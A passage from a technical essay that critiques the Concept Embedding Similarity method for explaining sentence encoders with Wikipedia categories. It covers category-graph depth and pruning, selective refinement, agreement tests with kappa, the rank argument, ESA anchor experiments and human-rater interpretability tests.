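Cycles involve only a small part of the category graph, but they can affect many paths. *Fundamental statistical features and self-similar properties of tagged networks* (2008) examined the English category graph of October 2007, which had 265,432 categories and 543,722 links. Only 4,980 categories and 13,164 links, about 2% of each, were part of a cycle. *Wikipedia Arborification and Stratified Explicit Semantic Analysis* describes an experiment that followed category links upwards from the 2,782,242 pages of the French Wikipedia. More than 2.1 million paths ended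 in one of just 50 cycles, of which 38 were pairs of categories linking to each other and 12 were loops of three categories.

Depth is well defined even in a graph with cycles, because it is measured along the shortest path and going around a loop only makes a path longer. The usual way to remove cycles also leaves depths unchanged. *Entity Extraction from Wikipedia List Pages* and *Evolution of Wikipedia's Category Structure* both remove links that run from a deeper category to a shallower one or between two categories at the same depth. These links are never on a shortest path, because every link on a shortest path leads to a category one level deeper.

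The links that distort depth run in the allowed direction, from a category near the root directly to a narrow topic. For example, a link from a main topic to "Organizations associated with the COVID-19 pandemic" creates no cycle and may even be a correct is-a link. A graph can therefore satisfy all the rules for a hierarchy and still put a narrow topic at the same depth as a broad one.

### Information content and the basic level

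One alternative is to measure depth by the average path length from the root instead of the shortest. Li and colleagues similarly weight an article's ancestor categories by the average number of steps between the article and each category. If three paths from the root to a category have lengths 2, 7 and 9, the shortest path gives a depth of 2 and the average gives 6. Averaging reduces the influence of one unusual link, but chains of organizing categories, like the one above The Beatles albums, still inflate the result.

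Information content measures specificity by how much a category covers. Philip Resnik introduced it for comparing concepts in a hierarchy of English words in 1995. For Wikipedia, one could let $N(c)$ be the number of articles in category $c$ or anywhere below it, and $N$ the number of articles in total:

$$\mathrm{IC}(c) = -\log_2 \frac{N(c)}{N}$$

A category that covers half of all articles has an information content of 1 bit, and one that covers 1,000 articles out of a million has about 10 bits. Suppose Albums covers 200,000 articles, Albums by artist 190,000 and The Beatles albums 50. Going from Albums to Albums by artist adds a full level of depth but only 0.07 bits, while going from there to The Beatles albums adds about 12 bits.

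A category's information content, unlike its depth, can never be lower than its parent's, because everything below the category is also below its parent. A shortcut from the root can't make a narrow topic look broad, because it doesn't add any articles to that topic.

Information content does depend on sensible links, since it counts everything that can be reached through them. One associative link from a small category to a large one gives the small category all of the large one's articles. *Structuring Wikipedia Articles with Section Recommendations* describes this kind of pollution when a program follows links through categories that are not real types. Cycles are also a problem for information content, though they do no harm to depth. Zoologie and Animal are each below the other, so they cover the same articles and have the same information content.

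The article count also depends on how much editors have written about a topic, so a pandemic with thousands of articles looks less specific than an obscure branch of philosophy with twenty. Information content still seems the better measure for choosing concept sets, provided that someone has removed the worst links first. It would separate Public health from the pandemic organizations if Public health covers far more articles, as seems likely.

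Neither measure shows which level a reader would find most useful. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people prefer a middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. Most people shown a picture of a kitchen chair call it a chair, although "furniture" and "kitchen chair" are also correct. People could list many features that chairs share but few that all furniture shares, and they could add only a few more for kitchen chairs. The basic level is therefore the most general one at which the members of a category have a lot in common.

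If the same holds for topics, a good concept profile would use mainly basic-level categories. No fixed depth would supply them, because they lie at different depths in different parts of the graph. Rosch's experiments used everyday objects, though, and it isn't obvious what the basic level would be for public health or the philosophy of mind. The basic level also varies between people. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found in 1991 that experts on dogs or birds identified animals in their own field as quickly at a more specific level as at the basic one. A virologist may well want the concept Virus taxonomy where most readers would prefer Viruses.

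### The siblings score

Simhi and Markovitch did not use the wording of category names to clean their graph. They used a siblings score, which measures how consistently editors have filed a category and its neighbors. Let $S(c)$ be the siblings of $c$, meaning the other categories that share at least one parent with it. The score is the average share of $c$'s parents that a sibling also has:

$$\mathrm{sib}(c) = \frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{s \in S(c)} \frac{|P(c) \cap P(s)|}{|P(c)|}$$

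Suppose that $c$ has parents $p$ and $q$ and two siblings, one with parents $p$ and $q$ and the other with parents $p$ and $r$. The first sibling shares both of $c$'s parents and the second shares one of the two, so the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

The idea is that similar things tend to have similar parents. Categories for outbreaks of different diseases should mostly have the same few parents. If one of them also sits under a category for television news, its siblings there will have nothing else in common with it and will lower its score.

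Links can be compared by averaging over the children of one parent at a time. In the example, both siblings are children of $p$, so the average for that link is 0.75. Only the first sibling is a child of $q$, so the average for that link is 1. The link from $q$ looks more consistent, but a single sibling is little evidence.

Simhi and Markovitch removed 35% of the parent links in their graph on this basis, while *Entity Extraction from Wikipedia List Pages* removed half. The score works in any language because it ignores the names, but its formula gives it two weaknesses.

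A category with one parent and at least one sibling always scores 1. Each of its siblings has that parent by definition, so each shares 100% of its parents. If the only link above Virus taxonomy came from Viruses, the score would be perfect, although the link is not an is-a link. The score can find a link that disagrees with a category's other links, but when there are no others it has nothing to compare. (This does at least prevent the pruning from cutting such a category off from the graph. A category with no siblings at all needs a separate rule, because the formula would divide by zero.)

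The score can also be low when every link is correct. The guideline correctly puts "British writers" under both "Writers by nationality" and "British people in arts occupations". If editors follow the same pattern elsewhere, "French writers" shares only the first of these parents and "British painters" only the second. Each such sibling shares one parent out of two, so "British writers" scores about 0.5, which is lower than the 0.75 in the example. Categories that combine two ways of sorting are very common on Wikipedia, so a threshold on this score probably removes many good links along with the bad ones.

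For CES, losing a good link is often harmless. The category keeps its name and therefore its anchor, and it stays in the graph as long as another path leads to it. Removing links never creates a shorter path, so pruning can make a category deeper but not shallower. This can correct the depth of a narrow topic that a stray link had placed near the root, but removing the wrong link can push a broad topic too far down.

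### Selective refinement

A set at one depth has the same level of detail for every subject. For an article about an epidemic, most of the 3,467 categories at depth 3 are irrelevant, and some useful ones may lie deeper. Simhi and Markovitch therefore give a second way to choose concepts, which adds detail only where a collection of texts needs it. The inputs are the graph, an encoder, some context texts and a target size for the set. The procedure is as follows:

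1. Start with the categories at depth 1.
2. Compute the concept profile of every context text, using the current set.
3. Average the profiles, so that each concept has one average score.
4. Take the concept with the highest average and add the best of its children to the set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set reaches the target size.

Suppose, for example, that the graph has only three categories at depth 1, there are two context texts, and the target size is 7.

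| Concept | Text A | Text B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mass media | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Technology | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Health has the highest average score, so the procedure expands it. Suppose its children are Public health, Hygiene and Nutrition, with average scores of 0.42, 0.30 and 0.15, and the procedure adds the two with the highest scores. The set then grows to five concepts: Health, Mass media, Technology, Public health and Hygiene.

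Text A and the virus sentence both score highest for Mass media. If either had been the only context text, Mass media would have been the first category expanded, and the first new concepts would have been kinds of media. Simhi and Markovitch used the first ten sentences of the article, and the resulting set contained Viruses and Disease outbreaks.

More context does not fully solve the problem. For vectors of length 1, averaging the scores gives the same ranking as scoring the average embedding, so the procedure uses only one vector to decide what to expand, however many texts there are. Suppose that two of four texts are about sport and score 0.6 on Sports, while the other two score 0.1, for an average of 0.35. A vague category that scores 0.4 on all four texts has a higher average, so the procedure expands it first, even though it describes only half the texts better than Sports does.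 Hubs have this advantage, and subtracting each concept's average score on unrelated texts, as in the centering correction, would reduce it.

#### Keeping or removing the parent

Simhi and Markovitch leave open whether an expanded concept stays in the set. If it stays, the profile can describe a text at two levels, which is useful for a text about health in general. But the profile becomes repetitive, since Health and Public health will often both score high for much the same reason. Removing the parent leaves more room for different subjects, but a general text may then have no suitable concept.

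Keeping the parent also causes a problem in the algorithm as printed, because adding children doesn't change the parent's score. In the example, Health still has the highest average after the first round, at 0.45 against 0.42 for Public health, so step 4 would select it again. The second round could add at most the one remaining child, Nutrition, which has little to do with the texts, bringing the total to six concepts. In the third round, step 4 would select Health again with no children left to add, so the loop would never reach seven concepts.

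The obvious solution is to mark each concept after expanding it and skip marked concepts. In the example, the second round would then expand Public health, which is presumably what a user would want. The printed algorithm doesn't include this step. Removing the parent from the set solves the problem without marking, because the parent can't be chosen for expansion again.

#### Using labels

When the context texts have labels, as in a classification dataset, the procedure can use them to decide where it needs more detail. This variant uses entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If a share $p_k$ of the texts that belong to a concept have label $k$, the entropy is

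$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose eight texts are closest to Health, four labeled "medical research" and four labeled "insurance". The entropy of their labels is 1 bit. If another eight texts are closest to Sports and all are labeled "football", the entropy there is 0, so dividing Sports further would not help to predict the labels. Dividing Health into child concepts such as medicine and health insurance might separate its two groups of texts.

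The variant based on average scores adds detail about what the texts have in common, while the variant based on entropy adds detail about what distinguishes them. The entropy variant is the natural choice for explaining a classifier, and Simhi and Markovitch also tested how well refined sets work in classification. It needs more care when the goal is a neutral description of one text, because the labels have influenced which concepts are available.

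### How the encoder influences its own vocabulary

A fixed-depth set contains the same concepts for every encoder. Under selective refinement, the concepts depend partly on the encoder under study, because the scores that determine which categories to expand are computed from its vectors.

This can hide an encoder's mistake. Suppose that an encoder confuses biological viruses with computer viruses, and that someone refines a set of concepts with an article about an epidemic. The highest average at depth 1 may then belong to a computing category. The next rounds add its children and grandchildren, and the set may reach its target size before it contains any category about disease. The final profile correctly shows that the encoder places the article near computing, but it can't show how near the article is to Disease outbreaks, because that concept was never a candidate. If the procedure had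 kept Health from depth 1, it would still be in the set, but one broad category gives little to compare with twenty narrow ones.

The reverse can also happen, and is harder to notice. If a set contains mostly disease categories, almost any text will get one as its top concept. For a sentence about the stock market from the same article, the top concept might be "Economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic" partly because the set has few other economic categories. The short list then looks precise and relevant regardless of how the encoder represented the sentence.

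A comparison between two encoders must use the same set of concepts for both, since otherwise their profiles may differ only because the candidates do. The shared set can be made by refining a set with each encoder and combining the results, or by choosing concepts without any encoder, for example by taking the categories that Wikipedia's editors gave to articles on the same subject. For a single encoder, the refined set can be checked by also scoring the text against a fixed-depth set. If a category outside the refined set scores higher than everything in it, the refinement has missed a concept that is closer to the text under that encoder.

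## Whether the concept profile preserves the encoder's information

A concept profile can replace the embedding in any program that takes a list of numbers. If the program then behaves as before, the profile has kept the information the program needed. Simhi and Markovitch used this idea to test the fidelity of CES, meaning how well a profile preserves the information in the encoder's embedding. They trained one classifier on embeddings and another on profiles, then compared the two classifiers' labels for new texts.

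### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Comparing the accuracy of the two classifiers, as most researchers would have done, can miss large differences between them. Suppose that each classifier labels 100 texts and gets 20 wrong, so both are 80% accurate. They agree on all 100 texts if they make the same 20 mistakes, but on only 60 if they never get the same text wrong.

Agreement also counts shared mistakes in the profile's favor, which is right for an explanation. If an encoder places a post about hockey among posts about baseball, a classifier that uses a faithful profile should misclassify the post too.

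Two classifiers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of texts to which the two classifiers give label $k$. Suppose that both label 90% of texts "business" and 10% "sport". They would agree on 82% of texts even if each handed out its labels at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, because they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

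### Results on seven datasets

Simhi and Markovitch used seven datasets of texts sorted by topic, with at most 10,000 texts from each. For each dataset, they built a set of 768 concepts by selective refinement, with the training texts as context, so each profile had as many numbers as an embedding from all-distilroberta-v1.

They tried two kinds of classifier. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, which sort texts by yes/no tests on single numbers, such as whether dimension 12 is above 0.03. They used 100 trees and limited each to at most five tests per text. A nearest-neighbor classifier finds the five training texts with the highest cosine similarity to the new text and gives it their most common label.

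| Dataset | Forests: agreement (kappa) | Forests: accuracy with embedding / profile | Neighbors: agreement (kappa) | Neighbors: accuracy with embedding / profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.61 (0.58) | 68.0 / 56.4 | 0.82 (0.81) | 86.9 / 78.9 |
| Yahoo | 0.63 (0.59) | 61.5 / 57.9 | 0.75 (0.73) | 69.2 / 65.2 |
| Ohsumed | 0.69 (0.58) | 41.5 / 40.4 | 0.75 (0.73) | 72.4 / 65.2 |
| DBpedia 14 | 0.85 (0.84) | 88.4 / 87.0 | 0.93 (0.92) | 94.0 / 94.1 |
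| AG News | 0.87 (0.83) | 85.7 / 84.9 | 0.92 (0.90) | 89.7 / 87.9 |
| R8 | 0.87 (0.76) | 79.8 / 79.9 | 0.92 (0.87) | 93.6 / 89.4 |
| BBC News | 0.96 (0.95) | 97.0 / 95.8 | 0.98 (0.97) | 97.7 / 97.1 |

Agreement is worth measuring because forests with similar accuracy can label many texts differently. On Yahoo, the forests' accuracies differ by only 3.6 points, but they give different labels to 37% of the texts. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance. The forests agree on 87% of texts in both R8 and AG News, but kappa is lower for R8, which implies that the R8 forests use a few labels so often that they would agree on almost half the texts by chance.

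On Ohsumed, a collection of medical abstracts, the two forests agree on 69% of texts although neither is right on more than 42%. They must therefore have chosen the same wrong label for at least 28% of the texts. Some of these shared errors come from both forests favoring common labels, but a kappa of 0.58 is too high for that to be the whole explanation. (The nearest-neighbor results for Ohsumed and Yahoo have the same agreement, kappa and profile accuracy, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

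The profile does worst on 20 Newsgroups, where forest accuracy drops from 68.0% to 56.4%. Some of the dataset's topics are closely related, such as PC hardware and Mac hardware, and the concept set may have too few categories to distinguish them.

An agreement of 0.61 is hard to judge without knowing the best possible value. Random forests use random samples of the texts and features, so two forests trained on the same embeddings would also disagree sometimes, perhaps often when there are 20 labels and each tree can apply only five tests to a text. Simhi and Markovitch don't report how often two such forests agree. An agreement of 0.61 would be a good result if the forests agreed on 70% of 20 Newsgroups posts, but a poor one if they agreed on 95%.

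### A similarity test without training

Another of their experiments avoids the problem because it doesn't use a trained classifier. It uses 1,000 triplets of sentences from Wikipedia articles, like the one in the Alice Arnold example. The task is to decide which of two sentences is more similar to a third, and the right answer is the one from the same section as the third.

Simhi and Markovitch answered each triplet once with cosines between embeddings and once with cosines between profiles. They had no context texts for refining a concept set, so they used all 3,467 categories at depth 3. The answers from the embeddings were correct for 72.6% of the triplets, and those from the profiles for 69.2%. The answers matched on 82.0% of the triplets, for a kappa of 0.64.

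Each triplet has only two possible answers, so these figures also determine how often both methods made the same error. Both were right on 61.9% of the triplets and both were wrong on 20.1%. The embeddings were wrong on 27.4%, so the profiles repeated about 73% of the encoder's errors. If the errors had been independent, the two methods would have agreed on about 59% of the triplets instead of 82%.

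This is good evidence that the profiles carry information about this particular encoder, including where it departs from Wikipedia's division into sections, but much weaker evidence that the concepts are why they do.

### The rank argument

For embeddings of length 1, the profile is $p = M l$, where $l$ is the embedding and each row of $M$ is one anchor. Suppose that $M$ has full column rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others. This is true whenever the anchors together cover every direction in the embedding space. Anyone who has the profile and the anchors can then calculate the embedding exactly:

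$$l = (M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top p$$

In the earlier example with three dimensions, the scores 0.96, 0.48 and 0.36 give three equations with three unknowns, and the only solution is the original embedding, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The formula does not use the concepts' names. Any 768 texts, such as recipe titles or random newspaper sentences, would work as anchors for a 768-dimensional encoder if their embeddings were linearly independent. A profile built from them would preserve all the information in the embedding, so high agreement between classifiers would not show whether the encoder organizes texts by topics like those in Wikipedia.

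*Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) uses this kind of inversion to decode relative representations, which are also lists of cosines with anchors, into the vector spaces of different models. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) notes that cosines preserve only angles, so they cannot restore a vector's length. That loss doesn't matter for an encoder whose vectors all have length 1.

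The argument applies only if the concept set is large enough. The 37 categories at depth 1 and the 706 at depth 2 are too few to determine 768 numbers, but the 3,467 at depth 3 are probably enough. A refined set of 768 concepts is just enough if no anchor is redundant, but Simhi and Markovitch don't report the rank of $M$. Near-duplicates such as COVID-19 pandemic in Europe and COVID-19 pandemic in Asia may leave some directions almost uncovered. The formula would still work in principle, but small rounding errors in the scores could cause large errors in the embedding.

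Some of their other results are also what we would expect from the rank argument. Replacing plain category names with richer descriptions barely changed the agreement between forests. Deleting each parent concept after expanding it altered the concept set but changed the agreement by at most 0.02. These effects would probably be larger if the exact choice of concepts mattered a great deal.

### Why agreement is still below 1

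The classifiers disagree because both kinds depend on how the information is encoded as well as on what information is there. They can therefore disagree even if the profile contains the whole embedding.

A nearest-neighbor classifier depends on cosines, and a change of anchors can alter those without losing anything. The dot product of two profiles is

$$(M l_1) \cdot (M l_2) = l_1^\top (M^\top M)\, l_2$$

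so the matrix $G = M^\top M$ determines how much each direction counts. If $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, every direction counts equally and all cosines stay the same. If many anchors point in a similar direction, that direction counts more.

Suppose that an embedding has two dimensions and that a concept set has nine health concepts, all with the anchor (1, 0), and one sports concept with the anchor (0, 1). A text about sports injuries has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine is 0.8 with a pure sports text at (0, 1) and 0.6 with a pure health text at (1, 0), so the sports text is its nearest neighbor. Each text's profile keeps both numbers from its embedding but includes the health score nine times. Between profiles, the cosine with the sports text drops to 0.41 and the cosine with the health text rises to 0.91, so the health text becomes the nearest neighbor.

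Selective refinement tends to create this kind of imbalance because it adds many concepts in the subjects it expands. But if the favored directions are the ones that separate the labels, the profile can do better than the embedding, as it does by 0.1 points on DBpedia 14.

Forests are sensitive in a different way, because each test in a tree uses only one number. A tree that uses profiles can test whether the score for Viruses is above 0.5 in a single step. In the embedding, the same test involves a weighted sum of up to 768 dimensions, which a tree can only approximate with many steps, and these trees have at most five. Likewise, a tree that uses profiles would need many steps to approximate a test on a single dimension of the embedding. Even rotating the space, which leaves every cosine unchanged, would therefore change a forest's decisions. This is probably one reason the forests agree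 less than the nearest-neighbor classifiers on all seven datasets.

At the other extreme, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum $w \cdot p$ of the concept scores, which equals $(M^\top w) \cdot l$, a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions. If $M$ has full column rank, every linear rule for embeddings has an equivalent for profiles. Training only for the best fit, with no penalty on large weights, would then produce the same decisions from embeddings and profiles, so the agreement would be 1 for any such set of anchors.

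The agreement scores are thus best understood as a measure of how easily simple classifiers can use the information in a profile, which is still useful to know. If all the anchors were nearly parallel, the profile might preserve the embedding only in the sixth decimal place of each score, and the forests and nearest neighbors would probably do badly. The results rule out that failure for topic classification.

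### What random anchors would preserve

A set of random anchors would probably score well on the same tests. If the anchors are random vectors spread evenly in all directions, $G$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix as their number grows. The cosine between two profiles then typically differs from the cosine between the two embeddings by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ anchors. This difference is about 0.04 with 768 anchors and about 0.02 with 3,467.

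Wikipedia's category names cluster by subject, so random vectors might preserve an encoder's nearest neighbors better than the categories do. Random sentences would probably fall somewhere in between, because any crowding in the encoder's space would affect them too. Moschella and colleagues observe that the choice of anchors directly affects how much a relative representation can express, so some random sets would do better than others.

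Simhi and Markovitch recognized part of this problem. Right after the classification results, they introduced their thought experiment about dimensions labelled with random English words. There, $M$ is the identity matrix, so agreement is perfect whatever the labels are. High agreement and readable labels together are therefore not enough.

Unlike the labels in this imaginary method, those in CES are not arbitrary, because the encoder computes each anchor from the concept's name. But the agreement tests cannot detect this advantage. Shuffling the names of all 768 concepts after computing the scores would make the profiles useless to a reader but would not change any classifier's decisions.

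### Explicit Semantic Analysis without concepts

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), the forerunner of CES that scores texts against Wikipedia articles by counting words. Gabrilovich and Markovitch attributed ESA's success to the fact that each article describes one distinct concept. *The ESA retrieval model revisited* (Anderka and Stein, 2009) called this explanation the "concept hypothesis" and concluded that it does not hold.

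Stein and Anderka (2009), in *Collection-Relative Representations*, describe the experiments in more detail. They kept ESA's procedure but changed the index collection, the set of documents that serve as anchors. One collection consisted of Wikipedia articles. For another, they merged random groups of ten articles so that no document was about a single concept. They also used Reuters news stories, which are not encyclopedic, and vectors of random numbers in place of documents.

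They repeated Gabrilovich and Markovitch's original test, in which people had rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs among 50 news documents. They added a search task, TREC-8, with 50 queries and 528,155 documents. The measure there is mean average precision, which is higher when the relevant documents come nearer the top of the results. With 10,000 anchors, the results were as follows:

| Anchors | Correlation with human ratings | Mean average precision on TREC-8 |
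|---|---|---|
| None (the text's own word counts) | 0.717 | 0.110 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.784 | 0.160 |
| Merged Wikipedia articles | 0.767 | 0.168 |
| Reuters news stories | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Wikipedia articles, no extra weight for rare words | 0.724 | 0.141 |
| Random vectors, no extra weight for rare words | 0.716 | 0.132 |

Merging the articles made little difference, and news stories worked at least as well as an encyclopedia. The last two rows leave out ESA's extra weight for rare words because random vectors have no word frequencies to calculate it from. On the human ratings, Wikipedia without that weight beats plain word counts by only 0.007, so most of ESA's advantage there seems to come from the weighting rather than the concepts.

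The matrix $G$ explains much of this. ESA's scores have the same form as $M l$, with word counts in place of an encoder's vector. $G$ strongly connects words that often occur in the same anchor documents, so a text about a "virus" can match one about an "infection". Any large collection of real text can supply such connections, whether or not each document covers one concept. *Econo-ESA in semantic text similarity* (Rahutomo and Aritsugi, 2014) accordingly describes ESA as a variant of an older method, the generalized vector space model, with Wikipedia as its collection.

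Random vectors supply no connections between words, so $G$ should approach a multiple of the identity and the results should approach those of plain word counts. On the human ratings, the correlation rose from 0.703 with 1,000 random vectors to 0.716 with 10,000 and 0.717 with 50,000, the same as with no anchors. This explanation doesn't account for the result on TREC-8, where 10,000 random vectors scored 0.132 and plain word counts scored 0.110.

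Getting the same results as the original representation is a shortcoming for ESA, which is meant to improve on word counts, but it would be ideal for CES, because its profiles are meant to preserve the encoder's representation of a text.

Egozi, Markovitch and Gabrilovich (2011), in *Concept-Based Information Retrieval using Explicit Semantic Analysis*, replied that Anderka and Stein had tested only one use of ESA, on a tiny and uniform collection of 50 news documents. They suggested that this might be why the Reuters stories had done best. The objection is fair for the human ratings, but the TREC-8 results come from a much larger collection and show the same pattern. (TREC-8 also consists largely of news, so it does not settle whether Reuters would do as well on other kinds of text.)

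Their other reply is that Wikipedia concepts are more meaningful to people than arbitrary documents, so they can help researchers and users follow the system's reasoning. This reply is harder to dispute, and it doesn't depend on whether the concepts make the similarity scores more accurate.

The content of the anchors also matters. *Insights into explicit semantic analysis* (Gottron, Anderka and Stein, 2011) used a probabilistic model of word weights to explain how the size and composition of the collection affect ESA's similarity scores. According to Rahutomo and Aritsugi, its practical proposal is to use anchor documents on the same topic as the texts being compared. Selective refinement does something similar for CES by adding concepts in the subjects of the context texts.

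### The missing control

Simhi and Markovitch compared their profile classifiers only with random guessing, which matched the embedding classifier on 5% to 25% of texts. They did not repeat the tests with random anchors. This control would keep the encoder, the classifiers and the number of anchors the same, but replace the category names with random words, unrelated sentences or random vectors. If the agreement stayed about the same, the scores in the table would reflect the algebra of $M l$ and would not be evidence for Wikipedia's categories.

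That is the most likely outcome with 768 anchors. The control would be more informative for smaller sets, where no choice of anchors can preserve everything. With 37 random vectors, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.16, enough to change many nearest neighbors. If agreement stayed high with 37 well-chosen categories but not with 37 random anchors, that would be evidence that the categories match distinctions the encoder makes. Simhi and Markovitch mention that sets much smaller than 768 worked almost as well, but give no figures.

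The short list that a person reads also loses information. There are about 450 million ways to choose and order three concepts out of 768, so the list carries less than 29 bits, while an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers takes up 24,576 bits. Nobody can recover the embedding from three names, so the rank argument no longer applies, and the choice of concepts and their names starts to matter. Simhi and Markovitch tested lists of three concepts with human and model raters, rather than with classifiers trained on the full profile.

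## Whether people can read the encoder's view from the concepts

To test whether the top few concepts are enough to predict what a classifier will do, Simhi and Markovitch showed three graduate students the top three concepts of a hidden text and had them choose which of two classes it belonged to. They compared the students' majority vote with the choices of classifiers trained on the original embeddings, not with the text's true class.

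Suppose the concepts are Viruses, Disease outbreaks and Virus taxonomy, and the classes are medicine and space. The students will presumably vote for medicine. If the classifier also chose medicine, the two answers match, even if the text came from a forum about space flight.

### A test in which half the texts are errors

The test used 20 texts from each of three datasets and 17 from Ohsumed, the collection of medical abstracts. Simhi and Markovitch picked about half of the texts because the classifier had misclassified them.

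In an ordinary sample, people could match a good classifier's answers without learning anything about it. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, anyone who recognizes the true class will match it 95% of the time. But if the sample has 10 texts that the classifier got right and 10 that it got wrong, a rater who always picks the true class will match it on only 10 of 20, no better than tossing a coin. To match it on 17, raters have to choose the same wrong class as the classifier on at least 7 of the 10 texts it got wrong.

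The students' agreement with a random forest was 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.65 on the four datasets, the third of which is Ohsumed. Their agreement with a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the embeddings of each class and picks the class with the closest average, was 0.80, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75, in the same order.

These samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different. For an observed agreement $\hat p$ on $n$ texts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

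$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Texts matched | Agreement | 95% interval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.95 | Forest |
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.92 | Forest; nearest centroid |
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.89 | Nearest centroid, on two datasets |
| 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.82 | Forest |
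| 14 of 17 (Ohsumed) | 0.82 | 0.59 to 0.94 | Nearest centroid |
| 11 of 17 (Ohsumed) | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.83 | Forest |

The two lowest results are compatible with guessing. Overall, though, the students clearly did better than chance, matching the forest on 57 of 77 texts (0.74, interval 0.63 to 0.83) and the nearest-centroid classifier on 60 of 77 (0.78, interval 0.67 to 0.86). The results can't show which datasets are easier to read, since only four texts separate 0.85 from 0.65.

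The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of texts, and three graduate students are a narrow sample of readers. A majority vote is more reliable than a single reader. If three readers err independently and each matches the classifier 76% of the time, their majority matches it about 85% of the time.

### Encoders as raters and names for single dimensions

Simhi and Markovitch also ran the test with sentence encoders in place of the students, which makes it easier to test many more texts. Each encoder embeds the names of the three concepts and the two classes, then chooses the class whose name is closer to the concepts.

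They compared CES with three baselines, each of which names every dimension of the original embedding. The baselines explain a text by listing the names of its strongest dimensions. CES matched the classifier more often than the baselines in all but two cases.

An older method for single words shows how such naming can work. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) sorted more than 6,500 words into 110 categories and studied their 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. For each dimension and category, they measured how far the values of the category's words differ from those of all other words:

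$$W = \frac14 \ln\!\left(\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2} + 2\right)\right) + \frac14\,\frac{(\mu_p - \mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words in that dimension, and $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are those of the other words. The category's mean alone can be misleading. For example, words for jobs averaged 0.38 in dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37 there, so the dimension may have nothing to do with jobs.

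In dimension 133, words about cars had nearly the same mean as the vocabulary (−0.08 against −0.04) but a much smaller standard deviation (0.15 against 0.35). The formula gives a distance of about 0.16, nearly all of it from the difference in spread. That difference is information about cars, but "cars" would be a bad name for the dimension in an explanation that lists a text's highest values, because words about cars sit near the middle of the range.

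In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found that a baseline using a model's own dimensions can do reasonably well, even though those dimensions need not line up with concepts, so beating such a baseline may be meaningful evidence. They gave language models various concept explanations of text classifiers and asked them to predict the classifiers' outputs. Explanations based on the classifier's own dimensions, which in the simpler version showed the words that activated each one most and least, ranked fourth of seven. They came behind three methods that learn new directions, but ahead of two standard techniques for compressing vectors and no explanation at all. Most of these classifiers had been trained for their tasks, which may have made their dimensions more meaningful than those of a general sentence encoder.

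#### When the rater is also the encoder being explained

A more serious problem arises when the same encoder supplies the embedding and does the rating. When the rater encodes a concept's name, it reproduces the exact anchor that CES used to select the concept. Three such anchors together point roughly toward the original text, so the rater can often recover the right class even if the names mean nothing to a person.

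A person would count the name "Viral marketing", which ranked high for the virus sentence, as evidence for advertising, but all-distilroberta-v1 may well count it as evidence for medicine when used as a rater. Even meaningless strings of letters would work as names for this rater if their embeddings lay in the right places.

A different encoder makes a better rater, but two encoders trained on similar text pairs may share the same odd associations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in methods that use one language model to describe another's internal vectors in words. When the describing model had learned facts that the other model hadn't, its answers often came from those facts.

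### What raters could know without the encoder

Choosing between two classes takes only one bit of information, far less than a list of three concepts can carry. If the classes are medicine and space, Hygiene would lead the students to the same answer as Virus taxonomy. The test shows that the top concepts give the right broad subject, but not that they are the right concepts within it. Someone reading a profile usually wants to know which concepts within the subject are right, particularly at depth 3.

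The choice is even easier when concept names resemble class names. Suppose one class is baseball and the concept set contains Baseball. That concept's score is the similarity between the text and the class's name, so ranking it first is almost the same as classifying the text. A match then mainly shows that two classifiers built on the same embedding agree.

Simhi and Markovitch also used feature selection, which keeps the concepts that best separate the classes. The explanation therefore depends on the labels and favors the concepts most likely to help with this particular choice. A user with a single unlabeled text could not select concepts this way.

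Another problem is that the classifier's errors may not be specific to the encoder. A forum post about the medical effects of weightlessness may be labeled "space", while both the classifier and a sensible reader would put it under medicine. The rater then repeats the classifier's "error" just by knowing what the text is about.

Such shared errors can be common. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments, using equal numbers of the classifier's right and wrong predictions. A language model that saw only the text, the task and the class names still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. It would have scored 0.5 by always giving the true class, so it must have repeated at least 40% of the classifier's errors on those datasets.

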